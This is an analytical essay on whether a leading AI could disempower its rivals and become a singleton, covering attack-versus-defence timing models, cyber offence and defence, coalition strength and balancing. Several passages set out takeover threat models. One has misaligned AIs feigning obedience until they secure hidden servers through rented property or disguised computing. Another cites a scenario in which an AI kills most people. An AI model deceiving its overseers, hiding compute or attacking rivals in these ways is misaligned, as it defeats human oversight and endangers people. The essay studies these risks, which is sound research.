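An attack here means any action that permanently disempowers a rival that has not completed its defence. The leader can attack TT + AT after its takeoff began. The follower's defence is ready LT + TT + DT after that same moment. The leader therefore wins if

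TT + AT < LT + TT + DT

Takeoff time is on both sides, so it cancels out:

AT < LT + DT

If both AIs' takeoffs take the same time, a ten-year takeoff is no safer for the follower than a one-week takeoff, because the slower pace delays both equally. But if the leader needed 12 months and the follower could copy its methods and finish in nine, the follower's lag would shrink by three months.

The condition favours the attacker because the follower starts later, by the length of the lag, and so must prepare its defence faster than the leader prepares its attack. If an attack takes 40 days to prepare and the lag is 30, the follower has 10 days to prepare its defence. If the lag is 50 days, the attack comes before the follower has finished its takeoff, and no defence could be fast enough.

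### From guesses to probabilities

Nobody knows these durations, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein show how to turn rough beliefs about them into a probability. The leader is certain to win if either the lag or the defence time is longer than the attack time on its own. In their example, someone expects the lag to be months, attack and defence to take days, and defence to take about half as long as attack. That person might assign these probabilities to the six possible orderings:

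| Ordering, longest first | Probability | Does the leader win? |
|---|---|---|
| lag, attack, defence | 0.70 | yes |
| lag, defence, attack | 0.20 | yes |
| defence, attack, lag | 0.01 | yes |
| defence, lag, attack | 0.01 | yes |
| attack, lag, defence | 0.04 | perhaps |
| attack, defence, lag | 0.04 | perhaps |

The four orderings in which the leader is certain to win have a combined probability of 0.92. This is a minimum, because in the other two orderings the attack takes longest but might still take less time than the lag and the defence combined. Almost all of the 0.92 (0.90) comes from the two orderings in which the lag is longest. The figure therefore follows mostly from the assumption that an attack takes days and the lag lasts months, and someone who thought an attack would take a year would get a far lower one.

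A more precise method gives each duration an average and a spread. Suppose the lag averages 15 days, an attack 30 and a defence three, so that on average the defence is ready 12 days before the attack. If the durations are normally distributed, with standard deviations of three days for the lag, three for the attack and one for the defence, the leader wins about 0.3% of the time. The leader's chance is this low because the spreads are narrow. If the standard deviation of the attack time were 15 days, it would be about 22%.

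Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also use the model to argue that limiting the AIs' resources could protect the follower. Suppose an attack takes 100 days, a defence takes 50, and the lag is 51. The leader attacks on day 100, one day before the follower's defence is ready, and wins. If scarce resources make both attack and defence take 50% longer, the attack comes on day 150, but the defence is ready on day 126 (51 + 75), so the follower survives.

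The follower is safe whenever the lag is shorter than the difference between the attack time and the defence time, and slowing both down widens that difference. The example is so finely balanced that a 3% slowdown would be enough to make the follower safe. But a shortage of chips would probably delay the follower's development too. If the lag also rose by half, to 76.5 days, the defence would be ready on day 151.5 and the leader would win again. And if defence takes longer than attack, slowing both down doesn't help the follower.

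A constant lag becomes more dangerous as AI speeds up. If better AI made attack and defence ten times faster, attack would take 10 days and defence five, so any lag of more than five days would be fatal.

### When attacking pays

So far the leader attacks automatically. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein next suppose that it compares the expected results. Let V be the value it puts on a successful attack, F the value of a failed one, N the value of not attacking, and p its estimate of the chance of success. It attacks if

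p·V + (1 − p)·F > N

which is the same as p > (N − F)/(V − F), as long as V is greater than F. Suppose V is 100 and N is 20. If a failed attack is worth 10, the leader attacks whenever it thinks it has more than an 11% chance. If a failed attack is worth −100, it needs more than a 60% chance. And if failure costs nothing, so that F equals N, any chance of success is enough.

A failed attack might end the leader's trade with the follower or provoke retaliation. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think that without a substantial penalty of this kind, the leader will almost always attack and the follower will almost always defend. Their conclusion about the follower assumes that a successful defence is roughly as good as never being attacked, which means that defending takes very few resources. In practice it can take many, and a follower that doesn't expect an attack may delay its defence. The leader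 could then win even if its attack was slow.

A follower could also attack first, but it would succeed against a leader that was defending itself only if

AT + LT < DT

If the follower lags by 30 days and an attack takes 10, the follower's attack could succeed only if the leader's defence took more than 40 days. The follower would also risk being undefended when the leader attacked. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore expect followers to defend. They expect the leader to attack, because they think a failed attack would leave it roughly as well off as a successful defence. But a failed attack would be more dangerous than they assume if the leader had many rivals and the attack alarmed all of them.

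### Several followers, and doubt about who leads

A leader has to beat every follower to be the only AI left. It must divide its resources between the attacks, so each attack takes longer, and each additional follower is another chance to fail. If it had an 80% chance of beating each follower and the results were independent, it would have a 33% chance of beating all of them if there were five and an 11% chance if there were ten.

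Attacks on different followers may not succeed or fail independently. If all the followers run the same software, they share the same weaknesses, and ten followers are little safer than one. For this reason Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein recommend variety among AIs, although they concede that variety might make it harder to align all of them with human interests. Followers far behind the leader add little protection through their own defences, because the leader has more time to attack them. Having more projects helps mainly if it puts one close behind the leader.

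Doubt about who is ahead also discourages attack. An AI might be sure that it and its rival are six months apart but think it equally likely to be ahead or behind. An attack from six months behind will rarely work, so its chance of success is about half what it would be if it knew it was ahead, for example 45% instead of 90%. In the example above, it would still attack if failure did it little harm, but not if failure were worth −100.

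Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein add that an AI that may be behind has more reason to defend, because it is more likely to be attacked. This holds only if the AI is also unsure of the three durations. An AI that is certain the leader's attack will come before the follower's defence is ready can't save itself by defending if it is behind, so it might as well attack and hope that it is ahead.

### How far can the model be trusted?

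The model treats success as certain if the attack comes before the defence is ready, and as impossible afterwards. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest an alternative in which the chance of success depends on strength. If the leader has strength S₁ and the follower S₂, the leader might win with probability

S₁^m / (S₁^m + S₂^m)

where m measures how much superior strength counts. A leader twice as strong as its follower would win 67% of the time if m is 1, and 89% if m is 3.

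The shape of the takeoff then matters, as Bostrom argued. When growth accelerates, rivals that stay a fixed time behind the leader fall further behind in strength, which improves the leader's odds. The basic model leaves out this effect because its outcome depends only on timing.

The model also has only one round, but real attackers can often try again. If its failures went unnoticed, a leader with a 10% chance of success at each independent attempt would succeed at least once in ten attempts 65% of the time. If they were noticed, the follower would learn from them and other countries might join in against the leader, so repeated attempts would help the followers instead.

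The assumption that an attack permanently disables a rival is harder to justify. A company that kept secure copies of its AI could restart it, so the attack would lengthen the lag rather than end the race. The model makes an equally strong assumption in the defender's favour, that a completed defence lasts forever, but a defence that stops today's leader may not stop the same leader a year later. The model also leaves out bargaining, on the grounds that the leader would still gain by attacking after the follower had made concessions.

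Destroying a rival AI would not by itself create a singleton, since armies and governments would remain. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein picture conflict between AIs largely as cyber conflict, and say their model suits it better than an attempt to disempower humanity, which would be more like a conventional war. Within those limits, the model is useful mainly because it shows the need to estimate how much longer an attack takes than a defence, and whether the difference is greater than the lag.

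### Does AI favour cyber attack or cyber defence?

The AI researcher Beren Millidge thinks a cyberattack is the most obvious and fastest way for a leader to stop its competitors. Winning political influence or buying up the world's computing power would probably take longer than the few months separating rivals in a close race. If he is right, much depends on the offence-defence balance in cyberspace, meaning how easy it is to succeed at attacking compared with defending.

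Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein note that the balance between attacker and defender can change as both put in more effort. Suppose a program has ten flaws, and the attacker and the defender each find one at random. There is a 90% chance that the attacker has found a flaw the defender missed. If each finds five, the chance is over 99%. If each finds nine, it is 90% again, and if each finds all ten, it is zero, because the defender has missed nothing. AI that is good at finding flaws could therefore make software less safe for a while and much safer later.

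Potter, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, found that attackers already used AI widely, while defenders used it little, especially for fixing flaws and installing the fixes. The experts they surveyed expected AI to keep favouring attackers, but by a gradually narrowing margin. According to the US National Academies' consultation *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), AI will probably help attackers in the near term but could favour defenders later, given sustained investment. Attackers can automate much of their work, but defenders have to check alerts, coordinate teams and install fixes without breaking anything, which is harder to speed up.

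Figures on exploits and repairs support the near-term part of this forecast. The Costa Rica News' *AI Cuts the Time to Detect and Exploit Digital Vulnerabilities*, citing two industry reports from 2026, says attackers took an average of 63 days to exploit a flaw in 2018 and about seven in 2025. Meanwhile, the median time organisations took to finish installing repairs rose from 32 days to 43. If the attack time in the Lag-Attack-Defence model were seven days and the defence time 43, the attacker would win even with no lead.

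But an attacker who breaks into a computer is still far from disabling its owner for good. Eurasia Review's *AI Is Shrinking The World's Cyber Defense Window* describes a 2026 campaign in which an attacker using automated tools broke into systems at 395 organisations in 48 countries, but gained administrator control over the wider network at only 12 of the organisations that investigators identified. A leader trying to eliminate its rivals would need that wider control, and would have to gain it against well-defended targets.

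*The AI Revolution in Cyber Conflict* (Maschmeyer, 2026) argues that AI helps defenders more than attackers, especially in conflicts between states. Attackers rely on deception, which defenders have to detect, and Maschmeyer thinks current AI is much better at detecting than deceiving. Large organisations also have more data for their defensive AI to use. He cites a 2025 campaign in which Chinese state-sponsored hackers had Anthropic's Claude carry out 80 to 90% of the work but succeeded against only a few of about 30 targets. He accepts that attackers may still win if organisations keep repairing security flaws slowly.

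Tests later in 2026 gave his argument some support. The Straits Times' *Decoys, safe AI hacking help cyberdefenders counter AI-powered attacks* reports that 21 AI models fell for decoys 78.5% of the time, compared with 37% for human hackers. The security company that ran this test has a commercial interest in the result. Another company found that all ten models it tested could break into a system, but at least half were unreliable in the later stages of an attack.

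These weaknesses may not last. Maschmeyer's cases predate Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Hindustan Times' *The war between businesses and hackers enters a perilous new phase* reports that this model and one other were so good at penetrating defences that their developers released them only to trusted firms. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the AI policy institute IAPS, cites a British government estimate that AI's cyber capabilities double every four months. A leader strong enough to threaten the world would be far more capable than the models in these tests. Millidge thinks the balance generally favours defence, particularly when defenders have their own AI engineers, but he suspects that a fully self-improved superintelligence would be very good at attacking.

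There may be no single balance between cyber offence and defence. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), which lists 44 expected effects of AI on cyber conflict, concludes that AI will help offence in some respects and defence in others. Much also depends on how well equipped the defender is. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that some well-equipped companies may be able to use AI to verify all their software, while most organisations depend on old software and have too few security staff. A leader's closest followers would be among the world's best-equipped defenders, but the hospitals and power companies that their countries rely on might be among the worst.

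Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein recommend giving defenders a head start, and releasing the strongest models to them first is a practical way to do it. The head start lasts only until someone unwilling to do the same has an equally good model. IAPS estimates that Chinese models are about seven months behind American ones. That would be ample time if organisations repaired flaws in 43 days, but much less so if AI found flaws faster than people could write the repairs.

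### Buterin's reply to AI 2027

Vitalik Buterin (2025), who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues in *My response to AI 2027* that followers don't need to match the leader to defend themselves. He was responding to a scenario that Kokotajlo, the blogger Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In its worse ending, a misaligned AI called Consensus-1 takes control of the world and kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030.

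Buterin objects that the scenario gives the leader enormous new powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly as they are. If the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest should be able to fit buildings with air filters and sensors that detect infections. He estimates that cleaner air could cut the transmission of airborne diseases fourfold, immediate warnings to infected people threefold, and stronger immune defences by a factor of 1.5, for a combined factor of 18. If each carrier would otherwise infect 15 people, each would now infect fewer than one, and the outbreak would die out. The estimate assumes that most people adopt all three measures and that the attacker doesn't find a way round them.

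He makes a similar case for computers. If developers can use AI to find every flaw before they release a program, an attacker with a slightly better AI has nothing left to exploit, as when both sides found all ten flaws in the example above. To protect people from persuasion by a superintelligence, he wants them to have their own slightly weaker AI that is loyal to them and checks what they are told.

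A high probability that an attack would partly fail might deter an AI that already had a powerful position to lose, though he does not claim that humans would win a war cleanly. In the terms used earlier, defence lowers p, and the leader's existing position raises N. Deterrence would fail if the leader expected to lose that position anyway, because N would then be low.

Buterin's argument assumes that no single AI controls all the world's police and military defences, can hack everyone else's defences at once, or controls information so thoroughly that nobody wants to prepare. He therefore considers it dangerous to help one company or country win the race, since a winner that turned out to be misaligned would have no strong rivals left. But Millidge points out that defences that protect people from a misaligned leader would also protect misaligned followers from an aligned leader.

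Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, thought a six-month lead would probably be too large to defend against, though he accepted that a real conflict would probably be messier than his scenario and that defence had better prospects if AI progressed more slowly. He also agreed that there were alternatives to building up one dominant AI. He would be more hopeful about defence if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader. But at least one of them would also need an aligned AI, and he expected the extra alignment work to take more than three months.

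Tom Davidson replied that a six-month lag shouldn't matter much if an AI takeover and the building of physical defences both take years. In the Lag-Attack-Defence model, this is true only if defence is faster than attack by more than the lag. If an attack takes 36 months, a defence takes 24 and the lag is six, the defence is ready after 30 months and the follower survives. If the defence takes 33 months, it is ready after 39 and the leader wins.

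Kokotajlo's more damaging objection is that there may be no independent follower. In his scenario, the leading companies absorb or crush their competitors before the attack, and the surviving AIs are all misaligned. The people who need protection have to ask these same AIs to build it. Abram Demski, commenting on Kokotajlo's post, added that the AIs could offer a poor defence, or none that would stop them. Davidson suggested asking human experts to draw up their own list of the best defensive projects, so that a good idea missing from the AIs' list would arouse suspicion. Kokotajlo doubted that the few people who were suspicious could persuade everyone else that a missing project was evidence of a plot.

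He also argued that a defender could survive an attack and still lose the war. France, for example, might make its power grid impossible to hack and still lose to an army of robots built by the combined industry of the United States and China. Yudkowsky doubted that people would build defences in time even when they could. He asked why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of chatbot-induced delusions before those delusions appeared.

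Buterin makes a strong case against the claim that the most capable AI could easily destroy everyone else, whatever they did. His case is less convincing as a forecast, because it assumes rivals that are close behind the leader, independent of it and willing to pay for defences before an attack. In Kokotajlo's scenario, those rivals are gone before the fighting starts. The two therefore disagree more about whether such rivals would still exist than about whether they could defend themselves.

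## Can many weaker agents match one stronger agent?

Followers that are each too weak to resist the leader might still be strong enough together. If we assume for now that they are all willing to cooperate, whether they can match the leader depends on how well the task can be divided among them, and some tasks can hardly be divided at all.

### When strengths add up

Production is easy to divide among agents. If each of five countries can build 20 drones a day, together they can build 100. Search is also easy to divide, as long as the searchers look in different places. Suppose the leader has a 40% chance of finding a certain security flaw within a month, and each of five followers has an independent 10% chance. The chance that at least one follower finds it is 41%, slightly above the leader's. If all five run the same model and look in the same places, their combined chance stays close to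 10%.

Adding followers helps much less when a problem is almost too hard for any one of them. If the leader has a 50% chance of solving it and each follower has a 1% chance, it takes 69 followers working independently to match the leader's chance. If no follower can solve the problem alone, adding more followers who work separately doesn't help.

A large group is well suited to guarding many targets, since every hospital and power station can have its own guard and the guards hardly need to consult each other. But this works only if the coalition can survive a few failures. If 100 sites all have to hold, and each has an independent 99% chance of holding, the chance that they all do is 37%. An attacker who needs only one way in will look for the weakest guard, so the strength of the others doesn't matter.

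In a battle, much depends on whether the followers can all fight at once. Under Lanchester's square law, a simple model of combat from the First World War, a side's fighting strength is proportional to the square of its numbers when every unit on one side can fire at every unit on the other. Suppose the leader has four robots, and five followers have one equally good robot each. Together the followers have a strength of 25 against the leader's 16, and they win with three robots left (the square root of 25 − 16). If the leader can catch them one at a time, each fight reduces its strength by only 1. It beats all five and finishes with a strength of 11, equivalent to about 3.3 robots.

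### How well do the followers have to pool their strength?

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's strength-based formula extends easily to a coalition. The leader wins with probability

s^m / (s^m + (c·F)^m)

where s is the leader's strength, F is the followers' total strength, c is how well they pool it, and m is how decisive an edge is. If c is 1, the followers' strengths simply add up. Economists call this kind of formula a contest success function and use it to model lobbying, lawsuits and wars.

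Suppose a leader of strength 4 faces five followers of strength 1. The table gives its chance of winning.

| How well the followers pool (c) | Their effective strength | Leader wins if m = 1 | Leader wins if m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 44% | 34% |
| 0.8 | 4 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 3 | 57% | 70% |
| 0.33 | 1.7 | 71% | 93% |

The two sides are evenly matched when c equals s/F, which is 0.8 here, whatever the value of m. A higher m makes whichever side is ahead more likely to win, so bad coordination hurts the coalition more. When c falls from 1 to 0.6, the leader's chance of winning rises by 13 percentage points if m is 1, but by 36 if m is 3. The value of m in a real conflict is hard to estimate. It is probably high in contests such as chess, where a slightly better player has many moves to exploit an advantage, and lower where luck matters a lot.

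The formula treats c as fixed, but c usually falls as a group grows. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, shows one reason for this. If a fraction p of a job can be shared among n equal agents, and the rest has to be done one step after another, the group finishes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

times as fast as one agent would. If 95% of the job can be shared, no group will ever be more than 20 times as fast as a single agent. If half of it can be shared, no group will be more than twice as fast.

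Dividing the speed-up by n gives a value for c. For five followers, c is 0.83 if they can share 95% of the work, 0.71 if they can share 90% and 0.33 if they can share half. Only the first of these is enough to match a leader of strength 4. If they can share 90% of the work, doubling their number to ten raises their effective strength from 3.6 to 5.3, which is enough, but each further recruit adds less. Even an unlimited number of followers would be only ten times as fast as one, so a leader 12 times as fast as a single follower would finish ahead of any such coalition. Since Amdahl's law ignores the time that agents spend talking to each other, real groups should do worse.

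### Speed, numbers and quality

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes three forms a superhuman mind could take. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds, organised so well that together they far outperform any existing mind or organisation. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly cleverer, much as people are cleverer than other animals.

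A coalition of followers would be trying to become a collective superintelligence. Bostrom expects this form to do best at problems that people can divide into parts and work on in parallel, such as building a space shuttle. A speed superintelligence has an advantage on other problems because it also completes the steps that can't be divided faster. If only half of a job can be divided, four agents finish it 1.6 times as fast as one agent, while a single agent that thinks four times as fast finishes it four times as fast.

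Quality is the hardest of these advantages to make up for with numbers. Bostrom doubts that an office building full of hack writers could produce a novel equal to a great one by a solitary genius. Many problems in science and strategy are less extreme, because people can often recognise and use a good idea that they couldn't have come up with. Once the leader has used a new weapon or training method, the followers may be able to copy it. They would still be vulnerable to a plan that succeeds the first time and leaves them no chance to learn from it.

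Bostrom also argues that each form of superintelligence could eventually build the other two. A coalition that couldn't think as well as the leader might therefore use its numbers to develop an AI that could. But developing that AI would take time, and the coalition is already behind.

### Groups against one stronger player

Chess and Go are useful tests because a team has to agree on one move at a time, so more suggestions help only if they lead it to choose a better move.

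In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world's leading chess player, played a single game over the internet against a "World Team" of more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries, who chose each move by plurality vote. Three years earlier Anatoly Karpov had easily beaten a crowd that voted in a similar way, and the organisers wanted a better contest. They recruited four young players to recommend moves, set up a discussion forum and allowed a slow pace of play. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, and wrote that he had never put as much effort into any other game.

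The World came close because it was well organised. One of its advisers, the 15-year-old American women's champion Irina Krush, gathered suggestions from the forum and from strong grandmasters into a single, constantly updated analysis. Voters chose her recommendation on every move from the 10th to the 50th. Later computer analysis showed that the position after the 50th move was a draw with best play. On the 54th move Étienne Bacrot, the highest-rated of the four advisers, recommended a move that would have kept the draw. The voters instead chose Krush's recommendation, which lost.

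The crowd's size probably mattered less than a few dozen people who worked hard on the analysis, some of whom were very strong players and many of whom used chess programs. So the game wasn't purely one expert against amateurs. Later results fit this reading. Paul reports in *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world’s top chess player* that the former world champion Viswanathan Anand beat about 70,000 people in 2024, and that Magnus Carlsen beat a crowd from his native Norway in 2014.

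But Carlsen only drew against one crowd in 2002, when he was 11, and against another in 2025. TarjeiJS, in *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players*, describes the 2025 game, which lasted 32 moves over six weeks, with five coaches advising the voters. The game was Freestyle chess, which shuffles the pieces' starting positions, so neither side could rely on memorised openings. The crowd nearly lost on the fifth move, when 35% voted for a blunder that would have given away a piece, and a better move beat it by only 700 votes. After a later scare, the voters became more organised, looking for moves that might lose the game and trying to agree in advance on replies to Carlsen's likely moves. Carlsen said they played soundly and, after the opening, never gave him a chance.

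A draw with the leader would be enough for followers that only want to prevent a singleton. A draw may be easier to get in chess than in a real conflict, since a chess player who avoids serious mistakes can often draw against a much better one.

In Go, where draws are very rare, a team of experts did no better against a stronger program than an individual did. In May 2017 AlphaGo, a program built by the AI company DeepMind, played a team of five Chinese professionals: Zhou Ruiyang, Chen Yaoye, Mi Yuting, Shi Yue and Tang Weixing. The American Go Association's *AlphaGo Pair and Team Go wrap up* (2017) reports that the team could discuss every move and try out variations on their own board. The International Go Federation's *Go summit in Wuzhen to keep going* notes that all five were world champions. They resigned after 254 moves. The top-ranked player, Ke Jie, lost all three of his games against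 AlphaGo that week.

This was one light-hearted game, so it can't show how often five champions would lose. But it is a good example of a task on which strengths don't add up. The five had trained in the same tradition and probably shared many blind spots. If none of them could see why AlphaGo's move was good, discussing it helped them little.

### Teams of AI agents

Researchers can now run similar tests with AI agents, which are language models that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as web browsers. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with teams of agents running the same model. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, in 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. In some teams, the agents worked alone and a final step merged their results. In others, they debated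 with each other, reported to a coordinating agent, or did both. Each team had the same total computing budget as the single agent, so it could outperform the single agent only by using that budget better.

The results depended heavily on the task. In financial analysis, single agents succeeded 35% of the time and teams with a coordinator 63%. One agent could study regulatory filings while others followed different lines of research. On a planning task set in the game *Minecraft*, single agents succeeded 57% of the time, the best type of team 35%, and several agents working separately 17%. To craft an object, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and made it. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see, and used up its budget on messages about unnecessary steps.

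The other four sets of tasks showed smaller differences. The best teams were 9% better than single agents at finding information on the web, 6% better at office work and 2% better at tasks on a computer's command line. Every type of team did worse on software repairs, by 2% to 15%. The command-line and software results come from only 20 problems each, so small differences there mean little.

According to Kim and colleagues, teams tend to stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. The office work is an exception, since one type of team did slightly better than single agents that already succeeded 63% of the time. Even so, the tendency would hurt a coalition. As AI improves, single agents should pass the 45% level on more and more of today's tasks, and teamwork would then help only on harder ones.

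Kim and colleagues also report that agents working separately amplified errors 17-fold, compared with about fourfold for agents under a coordinator. These figures come from an analysis of the extra work recorded in the agents' logs. When the researchers counted failed tasks instead, teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents.

*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Amdahl's law applies to AI agents. Teams of one to five identical agents worked on coding projects with 20 parts each. In some projects 18 parts were independent of each other, and in others 16 depended on one another. Teams gained almost nothing on the highly dependent projects, even though the work was divided in advance. On the most independent ones, the average speed-up was 2.2 times, below the limit set by Amdahl's law. The shortfall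 came mainly from the OpenAI and Google models, while Anthropic's model came close to the limit.

When the agents had to divide up the work themselves, they ran into problems familiar from computer networks, such as conflicting changes to the same files. A coordinator can prevent such conflicts, but a slow agent can then hold up everyone else. Groups without a coordinator can reassign work more flexibly but have to communicate more. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), teams of agents developed applications, and the amount of text processed per agent was lowest with about eight agents and rose in larger teams. This gives an idea of how quickly the extra work of coordination builds up, but larger teams might still produce better software.

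A coalition of rival companies would probably contain different models, some much better than others. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) studied teams like this. Four models answered a question separately, discussed it for four rounds and then voted. On five sets of difficult questions, the teams scored between 6% and 41% below their best member. A team whose best member scored 80% alone would therefore score between 47% and 75%.

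Telling the models which of them was the expert didn't solve the problem. They still looked for a compromise between the expert's view and everyone else's, and larger teams diluted the expert's view even more. Human teams, by contrast, usually do as well as their best member once they know who that is. An AI coalition could avoid the problem by letting its best model decide, but the other members would then have to accept its decisions.

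The same habit of compromise also made the teams harder to sabotage. When Pappu and colleagues told one agent to sabotage its team, performance hardly suffered, because the others didn't give its arguments much weight. This would help a coalition if the dominant AI took over one of its members. A team that always obeyed its best member would be much easier to ruin, since the dominant AI would only have to corrupt that member.

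These experiments measure how well agents pool their strength (c in the formula), but they don't pit several weak models against a much stronger one. Kim and colleagues held the computing budget constant, whereas each new member of a real coalition would bring its own chips, so their results understate what a coalition could gain by growing. On the other hand, the agents in all these tests were trying to do the same job, and no opponent was trying to disrupt their communications.

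### The leader can have numbers too

So far the followers have outnumbered a more capable leader. An AI leader could have the advantage in numbers too, because it can copy itself. Training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so whoever has just trained a new model can use the same chips to run many copies.

A well-known estimate based on Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which forecasts how much computation human-level AI will require, implies that the computing power used to train the first such AI could run several hundred million copies of it for a year. That is over 100 times the size of the American armed forces, including reserves, and 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. If each copy had the skills of a good scientist, engineer or trader, the copies could earn money, rent more chips and run more copies. Together they could overpower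 humanity even if none of them was cleverer than a person.

The estimate is much lower for a model built like today's. Training a language model on a word fragment takes about three times as much computation as having it produce one, so the computation used to train a model on 15 trillion fragments could produce about 45 trillion. A copy that writes 50 fragments a second continuously produces about 1.6 billion a year, so the same computation could run just under 30,000 copies for a year. The two estimates differ by a factor of about 10,000, mainly because the higher one assumes that training will take far more computation relative to running the model. A leader might also own many more chips than it used for training. It could therefore have a large workforce, but the size of that workforce is very uncertain.

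Copies of one AI have advantages over a coalition of separate companies. They start with the same knowledge and probably the same goals, and have no trade secrets to keep from each other. But they don't automatically work well together. The teams that planned badly in Kim and colleagues' experiments were copies of one model, and so were the coding teams that gained nothing from extra members. Amdahl's law applies to the leader's copies as much as to the followers. So on a task that can't be divided, a leader with a million copies is easier to match than one that thinks a million times faster.

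The followers can also copy their own AIs, so each side's strength depends on how many chips it has and how much useful work it gets from them. Suppose the leader has 30% of the world's chips and gets twice as much work out of each chip as the followers do. Its strength is then 0.6, compared with 0.7 for the followers together. They match the leader only if c is at least 0.86. If c is 0.6 and m is 3, the leader wins 74% of the time.

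People often argue that powerful AIs owned by many companies and governments will keep each other in check, which works only if the AIs serve different interests. If AIs throughout the economy shared goals that conflicted with humanity's and were willing to act together, it would make no difference that thousands of organisations owned them. The AIs that people had counted on to counter a dominant AI would be part of it, and the coalition would consist of humans with few machines they could trust.

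Humans would still have an important advantage at first, because copies need electricity and chips. If the AIs were openly hostile, people could shut down or bomb the relatively few places that house most of the world's servers. The AIs would therefore have a strong reason to seem obedient until they had servers that humans couldn't reach. They might persuade or pay people to rent property for them, or break into a company's systems and make it appear that its servers were doing ordinary work. A small number of safe sites might be enough to start with, but they could hold only a fraction of the copies, and humans could switch off most of the rest until the AIs had built more.

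## Would the weaker agents hold together?

Even if followers could match the leader by acting together, they would still have to form a coalition and keep it intact. Political scientists call joining others against the strongest agent "balancing" and siding with it "bandwagoning". A leader that could beat any one follower may never become a singleton if followers usually balance, but it can defeat them one at a time if they bandwagon or stay out of the fight.

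### The case for balancing

Millidge draws his case for balancing from multiplayer empire-building games such as *Civilization*. A bigger empire has more cities, more science and more soldiers, so it wins more wars and grows bigger still. In games against computer opponents, one player usually gets so far ahead that the outcome is no longer in doubt.

In games between people, by contrast, everyone expands until the free land runs out, and a few players may lose early wars. The others then form alliances against whoever is strongest or most aggressive. After many rounds of diplomacy, most games settle into two blocs of nearly equal strength. The players can all see that a runaway leader would win, so they act before that happens.

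Millidge expects weaker AIs to ally against a leader, as players do in games. If several AIs appeared at about the same time, the first might be able to beat any one of the others but not several at once. He therefore expects a lasting oligopoly of AIs, unless the leader wins outright soon after it begins to improve itself or growth is extremely fast. He admits that such alliances are easier to form in games, where players communicate instantly and mostly care about winning. Second place in a game is also usually worth little, whereas a company or an AI might be content with a tenth of the world's wealth under someone else's rule.

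Balance-of-power theory makes a similar claim about states. Its central proposition is that no state comes to dominate a system of many states, because the other leading states combine against any that threatens to. *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) takes this formulation from the political scientist Jack Levy. In this theory, states combine because they want to survive and have no higher authority to protect them. Kenneth Waltz, the theory's best-known advocate, thought the proposition had held for as many centuries as we can consider.

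The AI researcher Matthew Barnett also argues from base rates that one AI is unlikely to take over while others of comparable power exist. Wealth among people, power among nations and revenue among companies are all unequally distributed, but a single agent rarely has more than 80% of the total. Rich people and companies are a poor comparison because they are subject to governments that stop them from seizing each other's property. States are a better comparison, and their record is more mixed.

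### Why followers stay out or change sides

A follower that stays out of the fight may benefit from the coalition's victory without bearing the burden of fighting. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that a leader of strength 4 faces five followers of strength 1, which pool their strength perfectly, and that m is 3. Survival is worth 100 to each follower. All five survive if the coalition wins, including any that stayed out, and none survives if it loses. Each percentage point added to the coalition's chance of winning is therefore worth 1 to each follower.

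| Followers in the coalition | Its chance of winning | Gain from the last to join |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2 |
| 2 | 11% | 10 |
| 3 | 30% | 19 |
| 4 | 50% | 20 |
| 5 | 66% | 16 |

If fighting lowers each member's payoff by 15, a coalition of five holds together, because any member that left would save 15 and lose 16. But the coalition may never form. The first follower to join would give up 15 to gain 2, and the second would give up 15 to gain 10. Joining isn't worthwhile until two followers have already committed.

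If a follower must give up 18 to fight, the fifth follower does better by staying out, and the coalition's chance of winning falls to 50%. If a follower must give up 21, none gains enough from its own contribution to make up for the loss, so nobody fights and the leader wins. Yet if all five had fought, each could have expected 45 (66 − 21) instead of nothing.

The leader can also buy followers off. With fighting costs at 15 again, each member of the full coalition expects 51 (66 − 15). Suppose the leader offers one of them a safe place worth 55 in return for fighting on its side. If that follower accepts, the leader's side has a strength of 5 against the coalition's 4, and the coalition's chance of winning drops to 34%. The remaining members now expect only 19 each, so the leader can buy the next one for slightly more than that. That makes the strengths 6 against 3, and the last three have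 only an 11% chance of winning, too low to justify the cost of fighting.

The leader has defeated five followers by paying two of them, and it paid the second much less than the first. A follower that expects the others to accept payment also has a reason to accept first, while the offer is high. All this assumes that the follower believes the leader's promise, and it may have little reason to.

### Fear of one's partners

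Even weaker agents that trust each other to fight may worry about what happens after they win. The economists Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin modeled this problem to explain who ends up in power in countries without strong institutions. In their model, each agent has a fixed strength, and any group with more than half of the total strength can remove everyone else. The survivors can then do the same to each other, and nobody can make a binding promise. A coalition is self-enforcing if no group inside it could remove the other members and then hold together itself.

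Suppose three agents have strengths of 3, 4 and 5. Any two can remove the third. But two agents of unequal strength can't form a lasting pair, because the stronger one could then remove its partner. The weaker one knows this and refuses to join, so no pair forms and all three survive. If their strengths are 2, 2 and 5, the strongest has more than half of the total and removes both of the others alone.

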